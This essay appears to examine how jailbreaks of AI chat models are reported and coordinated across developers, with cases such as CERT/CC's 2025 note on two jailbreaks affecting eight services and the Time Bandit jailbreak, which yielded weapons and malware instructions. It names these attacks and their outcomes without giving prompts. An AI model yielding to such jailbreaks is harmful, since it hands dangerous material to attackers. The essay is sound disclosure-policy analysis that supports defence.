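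CERT/CC may also give the flaw a CVE number, though typically only after the companies have declined to. A researcher can ask the CVE programme for one directly. A jailbreak is unlikely to get a number either way, because it rarely fits the CVE definition of a vulnerability. Many security teams track flaws by CVE number, so a business that uses the model may never hear about a jailbreak without one.

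The CVE programme may bring in more AI companies without changing this. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said in April 2026 that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the programme. But she was talking about the growing number of software vulnerabilities that AI models find, not about jailbreaks.

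Finally, CERT/CC publishes a note that lists the companies it contacted, the dates and their answers.

There have been two versions of VINCE since September 2026. On 17 September, CISA launched its own, VINCE-NT, to replace the original (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CERT/CC told users they could keep using the original, but that from 17 November they had to use VINCE-NT if they wanted CISA to act. For a flaw in an AI model, CERT/CC is probably still the better first choice, because AISIRT's specialists review the reports there. VINCE-NT makes more sense if the flaw threatens something CISA helps to protect, such as a power company's control system.

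### Two jailbreaks, eight services and one public reply

On 25 April 2025 the coordinator CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Two people had each reported a jailbreak. One jailbreak worked on eight services and the other on seven of those eight, with almost identical wording on each service.

| Company | Service | Date of CERT/CC's notice | Days until publication | Public reply |
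|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Google | Gemini | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | Meta AI | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Not listed | Unknown | None |

The coordinator reached at least seven companies, including two, DeepSeek and Mistral, for which the Future of Life Institute still found no public bug bounty in June 2026. The two finders would have had trouble reaching them all on their own. But the coordinator notified X 33 days after the first five companies, which left it about a third as much time as they had. The entry also lists X, the social network that offers Grok, rather than xAI, which develops it, so the notice may not have gone straight to the people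 who could fix the model.

DeepSeek replied that the first finding was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC's page therefore lists DeepSeek as "not affected", although the company didn't deny that the jailbreak worked. Someone who read only the status would conclude that DeepSeek's model had resisted the jailbreak.

CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the page shows only DeepSeek's statement and gives the status of the other six listed companies as unknown. Some may have answered privately. A business that relied on one of these models couldn't tell from the note whether its supplier had fixed the problem. It also couldn't look the problem up by CVE number, because CERT/CC's data record for the note doesn't contain one.

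The coordinator rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but more worrying because they worked so widely. The low rating may explain why the companies didn't reply. They might answer faster about a biological weapons jailbreak, but we can't tell from this one case.

### When developers move at different speeds

Suppose three developers receive a report of the same jailbreak. One blocks it in a week, another takes six weeks, and the third never answers. If the first company describes the technique as soon as its fix is ready, attackers have five weeks to use it on the second company's model and as long as they like on the third's. If everyone waits for the third company to answer, the technique will never be published.

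The first company with a fix should still install it at once. People who already use the jailbreak may notice that it has stopped working and move to a rival's model, but leaving the first model open wouldn't protect the others. The company should hold back its description of the flaw until a date that everyone knows from the start. A short extension is reasonable for a developer that is working on a fix, but not for one that hasn't replied.

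If the publication date is fixed, the company told last has the least time to respond, as happened to X. A researcher without a coordinator should therefore write to every affected company on the same day and propose the same date to each. If the researcher learns late that another developer is affected, they can either postpone publication or publish on time without the details. For a jailbreak, leaving out the details is usually better, because the public doesn't need the prompt to benefit from knowing that several models had a weakness and which companies have fixed it.

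Companies' rules can make it impossible to agree on one publication date for all the affected developers. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules and Anthropic's security bounty both require researchers to get the company's permission before publishing. A researcher who has accepted either set of terms can't promise to publish on CERT/CC's 45-day schedule. Contacting CERT/CC before submitting anything to a bounty is safer, although the researcher may lose the reward.

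### Whether the researcher may tell the other developers

In its disclosure policy of February 2025, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to send a separate report to each organisation. Researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere, including to OpenAI, and Anthropic promises that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures".

A researcher who finds a flaw in both ChatGPT and Claude can tell OpenAI how it affects ChatGPT, but may need Anthropic's written permission before telling CERT/CC how it affects Claude. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so someone with a jailbreak can't be sure that the promise applies. The exception is Anthropic's later programme for cyber jailbreaks, which explicitly allows such reports.

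The closed biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic are much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that the programmes' non-disclosure agreements don't clearly permit a researcher to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. A researcher in one programme could therefore know that a rival's model gives out weapons instructions and be afraid to report it.

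A company has some reason to worry about such warnings, since they could reveal its unfixed weakness to a rival. But the researcher can test the rival's model separately and report only those results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to make exceptions for other affected developers and for governments, which would be a small change for the companies. Until then, researchers should ask before signing whether they may report the same technique elsewhere, and get the answer in writing. If the answer is no, the public channels and CERT/CC are better choices for a jailbreak that works on several models.

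Developers could also pass on the warnings themselves. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explains how the company reports flaws it discovers in other companies' software. It usually tells the supplier privately, and may sometimes share the information with CISA or response teams like CERT/CC. The policy doesn't cover jailbreak reports OpenAI receives from outsiders, but a similar procedure would work for them.

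### Shared bodies, existing and proposed

Researchers have proposed two new bodies to do this work for AI. One, Longpre and Appel's Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting sites, application makers and government agencies. It would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret and handle requests for more time.

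Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would focus on jailbreaks. It would check who the researchers are, grade each jailbreak on a common scale and notify all affected developers at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them from a bounty the developers fund. It would also publish how often each company's models were jailbroken and how long the fixes took.

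The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its member companies to share information, including jailbreak data. The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, under an executive order of 2 June 2026.

| Body | Does it exist? | Does it take reports from outsiders? | Does it handle jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes, in at least one published case |
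| Disclosure Coordination Center | No, proposed in 2025 | It would | It would |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | No, proposed in August 2026 | It would, after identity checks | It would |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Yes | No public route described; members share with each other | Yes |
| Gold Eagle | Yes, since July 2026 | Partly; takes reports of software vulnerabilities, but CISA directs ordinary reports to VINCE | Nothing in its published role covers them |

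Gold Eagle, officially described as an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not with flaws in AI models. The order, as quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, refers to scanning for "software vulnerabilities" and distributing patches. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries.

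According to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), CISA calls Gold Eagle an additional reporting channel. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and the reports that qualify become cases in VINCE. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) quotes CISA's advice to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure, but that was in September, before CISA moved its own cases to VINCE-NT. A researcher who used an AI tool to find a bug in a chat app's login page might have reason to use Gold Eagle, but one with a jailbreak doesn't.

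The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is closer to what that researcher needs. Its members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a report to one of them could reach the other two. But the researcher can't count on this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on how much the members use the agreement. Developers outside the forum also wouldn't receive the warning this way.

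The Disclosure Coordination Center would have to work out which products contain a given model, which Longpre and Appel admit is difficult because companies often don't make this public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would depend on money from developers while grading jailbreaks of their models, so it would need protection from their influence. Its identity checks would make it harder for malicious people to get in, but also put off researchers who want to stay anonymous.

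CERT/CC already does much of what both proposals describe. It takes reports from anyone, contacts several companies and sets a date. It doesn't pay researchers or publish a common severity grade for jailbreaks, and a new body could usefully add both. But in the 2025 case CERT/CC had found contacts for seven companies, and six of them have no public statement on its page. A new clearinghouse could easily get as few public answers unless developers promised in advance to say, by a set date, whether their models were affected and whether they had fixed them, and they could make that promise to CERT/CC now.

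## Whether a published contact list improves reporting

The argument for publishing a list of AI developers' reporting channels has four premises:

1. People who find flaws often don't know where to report them.
2. Some of them therefore stay silent, post the flaw publicly or write to the wrong team.
3. A reliable list removes that obstacle.
4. The list costs little.

All four are plausible, but several of the best-documented failures happened to people who already had an address.

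### Finders who struggled to report

In November 2024 David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, discovered Time Bandit, a ChatGPT jailbreak that could produce instructions for weapons and malware. OpenAI pointed him to its bounty page on Bugcrowd, but he thought the material was too sensitive to give to a third party, according to a BleepingComputer article reprinted in Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*. He tried CISA, the FBI and other government agencies, but none helped. In December BleepingComputer, a security news site, wrote to OpenAI on his behalf. It got no answer, so it told him about VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (CERT/CC, 2025) records that CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published on 30 January, 45 days later.

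Kuszmar had an address early on, but it was the wrong one. OpenAI's bounty rules excluded jailbreaks and linked to a separate form for them, so a good directory entry would have been more accurate than the company's own advice. It could also have sent him to the coordinator CERT/CC weeks earlier. He went back to CERT/CC once he knew about it, and the following spring it passed jailbreaks from him and one other person to several developers. Reaching OpenAI didn't guarantee a complete fix, though. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, Time Bandit still worked with a few small changes after OpenAI had responded.

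Researchers at the security firm Wiz had no address for reporting flaws to DeepSeek when they found one of its databases open to the internet in January 2025. They sent their findings to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find, according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*. DeepSeek didn't reply, but somebody secured the database within half an hour (Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*). A contact list would have saved Wiz the search and kept the details out of unrelated employees' inboxes, but it could hardly have produced a faster fix.

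requilence (2025), a researcher who uses that name online, knew of two OpenAI channels and chose between them. Bugcrowd's terms seemed to forbid discussing a flaw even after the fix, so on 29 May 2025 requilence sent an encrypted report to OpenAI's disclosure mailbox instead. The report described what looked like other users' private conversations leaking out. An automated reply arrived, but no human answered, even after a reminder on 10 June. On 15 July requilence published a warning without technical details, and OpenAI's security team wrote back the next morning. Nothing had leaked. Some long audio files had reached the model as an empty request, and it had made up text in response. The fix was already in place. A short reply in June could have prevented a false public alarm, and requilence later apologised for the mistake.

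Some people who find flaws don't report them. In *The Responsible Disclosure Problem in AI Safety Research*, Laborde describes keeping the most harmful jailbreak results private for lack of a trusted intermediary. CERT/CC does roughly that job, so a list that included it might help. But Laborde also found Anthropic's address for jailbreak reports and dismissed it as "just an inbox" because it offered no safe harbour or timetable.

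Other reporters contact many organizations. In January 2026 an independent researcher posted *Copies of reporting attempts of actively exploitable universal zero-day level exploits*, a record of reports to Google, Anthropic, xAI, CISA and two other US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The researcher needed help choosing a recipient more than additional addresses.

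Not knowing where to report is therefore a problem, but it explains only some of these cases. It is even harder to tell how often this leads people to post jailbreaks publicly. Zhu and colleagues link the many jailbreaks on social media to hard-to-find reporting channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave blame NDAs, which they say leave people to choose between indefinite secrecy and posting on X. They add that some researchers publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. Neither account includes a count. A list would help people who post because they can't find a channel, but not those who found one but dislike its terms.

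### When the address is right and nobody answers

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at safety@x.ai, the company's own address for such reports, and got only an automated reply. A contact list couldn't have helped him, because he had already written to the right address.

In *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, another finder reports trying four of the company's channels in a week and waiting 94 days without a substantive answer. The modelbugbounty@anthropic.com address didn't even send an automated reply, although Anthropic's automated messages direct people there. Anthropic may have read the report and judged it unimportant, but the sender had no way of knowing.

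A list can thus have correct addresses even if developers don't reply. Better reporting requires both correct addresses and replies, because the aim is to get flaws to people who will deal with them. xAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's email without telling him, as DeepSeek did with Wiz. That would have protected users, but a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish.

Personal contacts seem to work better than public addresses. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper found that they had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get a jailbreak noticed. Even then, developers disputed its severity and set their own timetables for fixes. Publishing those employees' names in a directory wouldn't solve the problem of getting attention, because their inboxes would soon fill up too.

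Other obstacles remain even when the finder has the right address.

| Obstacle | How a list can help | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The channel excludes the flaw | Warn the finder and name another channel | The developer accepts such reports |
| Nobody answers | Name a coordinator and record past response times | The developer has enough staff to read and answer reports |
| An NDA or a ban on publishing | State the terms before the finder accepts them | The developer narrows the terms |
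| Legal risk | Show whether the safe harbour covers the planned test | The developer or the law protects good-faith testing |
| The developer fears creating evidence for a lawsuit | Very little | The law makes it safer to answer than to ignore a report |

Listing the terms matters because finders want different things. The finder requilence wanted to be free to publish. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) describes a sender who had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, a cloud software project, and complained that the project had made one of them public. The sender wouldn't have reported that flaw if they had known it would be made public. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' products, it prefers to write to a security email address and generally avoids bounty programmes, so a list of bounty pages would be little use to it.

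### The fear of creating evidence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers may have a legal reason to ignore reports. They quote a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Suppose a company receives a report of a jailbreak and doesn't fix it, and someone later uses the jailbreak to hurt people. The victims' lawyers could use the report to show that the company knew about the flaw.

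American law gives this fear some basis. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. Courts tend to excuse the company when a third party misused its product in a way it couldn't have foreseen. A detailed report makes that defence harder to use.

But ignoring the report doesn't get rid of the evidence, because the sender still has a copy and an automated reply shows that the message arrived. The company could argue that nobody read it, though that would be an awkward defence for a company that had asked for such reports. Misuse is also fairly easy to foresee without the report, since many AI companies publicly acknowledge the danger. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.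 If most developers answered jailbreak reports, ignoring them would become legally riskier for the rest.

Fixing the flaw is safer still, because reasonable precautions reduce both the chance of harm and the developer's liability if harm occurs. Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies to make realistic promises in their internal AI policies and keep them, because plaintiffs can quote those promises against them. For a reporting channel, that might mean promising a reply within ten days if the developer can't reliably reply within three.

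There is little direct evidence that liability explains the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away from the bill. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that it or any other developer had ignored a report for that reason. A small or disorganised team would explain xAI's silence just as well.

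### What it costs to receive more reports

A web page with 20 entries is easy to publish, but most of the work falls on the people who receive the reports. One example is curl, a free tool for transferring data with perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless AI-written reports.

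Stenberg had tried gentler measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a question to the form about whether the sender had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped somewhat.

Reports to curl fell sharply after its bug bounty ended, but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether the senders hadn't found the new address yet. If so, an up-to-date directory would have helped them find it.

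Later events suggest that the money mattered more. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without a bounty. Reports rose again, but the junk mostly didn't come back, and about 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. AI tools were also improving, so removing the reward may not be the only cause. This is mildly reassuring for a directory of AI developers, because most channels for reporting jailbreaks don't pay.

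Even good reports can overwhelm a small team. By June curl was getting more than one report a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*. If about 15% of those were real, the team had roughly five vulnerabilities a month to fix and 25 other reports to read and reject. The maintainers stopped accepting reports for all of July so they could rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Only serious flaws still go to HackerOne. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws, but says the project can't handle the current volume any other way.

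Other recipients describe the same pressure. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum on AI and vulnerability reports that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July. Some participants said they received at least ten times as many reports as before, and described duplicates, invented evidence and burnout. A minority saw no meaningful change. Obviously bad reports had become rarer, but many polished ones were still wrong, so staff could no longer judge a report by how professional it looked. The organisers treated their poll of participants as a trial, and people with a problem were probably more likely to attend.

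These complaints are about software bugs, not jailbreaks, and a large AI developer can hire more staff than a volunteer project can. Small open-weight developers and coordinators can't expand as easily. If a directory sent everyone with a cross-model jailbreak to CERT/CC, the channel that finally worked for Kuszmar, CERT/CC might get more reports than it could handle.

### Screening reports

A well-designed form can remove some of this work. FLARE-AI's short form already rejects illegal material. A form can also include a question about how many attempts succeeded. A sender who hasn't tested the jailbreak will struggle to answer it honestly, although an AI can invent the number.

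Software can also check a report before a person reads it. At the CVE forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool in development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It then assesses the report against the project's security policy and writes a summary for a maintainer to verify. An AI developer could go further and automatically run a submitted prompt a hundred times and count the harmful answers, but an expert would still have to decide whether those answers were dangerous.

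Automatic screening can discard a real flaw, however. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) includes an exchange from a security mailing list in which Jacob Bachmeyer raised this objection. He asked how a model could recognise its own hallucinations, since the same model might have written the report. He also said that many projects now throw away AI-written reports, often without replying. Screening should therefore decide which reports staff read first, and staff should check a sample of the lowest-ranked ones so that careful researchers who use the directory are not ignored.

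### False entries and leaked reports

An attacker could submit a false address to a directory that accepts public contributions and receive jailbreaks from everyone who trusted it. This could expose many more reports than a single misdirected email. The directory can reduce this risk by linking to the developer's own page and checking each address there before publishing it.

A report sent through the right channel can still leak. The curl project left GitHub partly because GitHub emailed each new report in full and gave the project no way to turn this off. Email may pass unencrypted through several companies' servers, so a private report of an unfixed flaw could end up on servers that neither the reporter nor the project had chosen. A directory could warn people about such a channel, but only if its maintainer knew of the problem.

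Having no list carries a similar risk, as Wiz's messages to DeepSeek staff show. A carefully checked directory would probably reduce misdirected reports overall, but an unchecked one could increase them because finders would have less reason to verify an address that looked official.

Maintaining a list also takes more work than its length suggests. curl changed its reporting instructions five times between the end of January and the end of October 2026. It moved to GitHub, returned to HackerOne, closed, reopened and then split its reports by severity. A list maintainer who checked on the first day of each quarter would have missed the month on GitHub and listed the channel as closed until October, although it reopened on 3 August. AI developers change their channels less often, but they also change their terms.

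### The missing evidence

No study found by December 2026 compares reporting before and after a contact directory was published. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates to future work. The notification experiments measured what happened after researchers sent a message, not whether a list led more people to send one.

We can't use the public cases to estimate how many people a contact list would help, because people tend to write about reports that went badly. Someone who used a published address, got an answer and saw the flaw fixed has little reason to blog about it. Someone who gave up after searching for an address for ten minutes may not write about it either.

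curl's month off comes closer to an experiment. The project had been receiving more than one report a day, and in July it received essentially none. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recalls a single report that somebody sent to his private email address. He expected a backlog when the form reopened in August. The first report arrived within 30 minutes, but only seven came that week, and the team had confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Seven is about a normal week, so most people apparently hadn't been saving up reports from July.

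This suggests that some finders neither wait nor look for another route when a channel closes. They may have lost interest, moved to other projects or found that their flaw wasn't real. But a closed channel is a much bigger obstacle than an address that takes time to find, and nobody knows how many serious flaws went unreported. curl's reporting form was closed in July. In September, when it was open again, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, and the team confirmed it within hours.

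The maintainer of a directory could test its effect by publishing entries for a randomly chosen half of 40 developers and adding the others six months later. The developers would have to share how many valid reports they received, how many had gone to the wrong team and how long each took to reach the right one. With so few companies, the test would detect only a large effect. An easier first step would be to add an optional question to every reporting form asking how the sender found the form.
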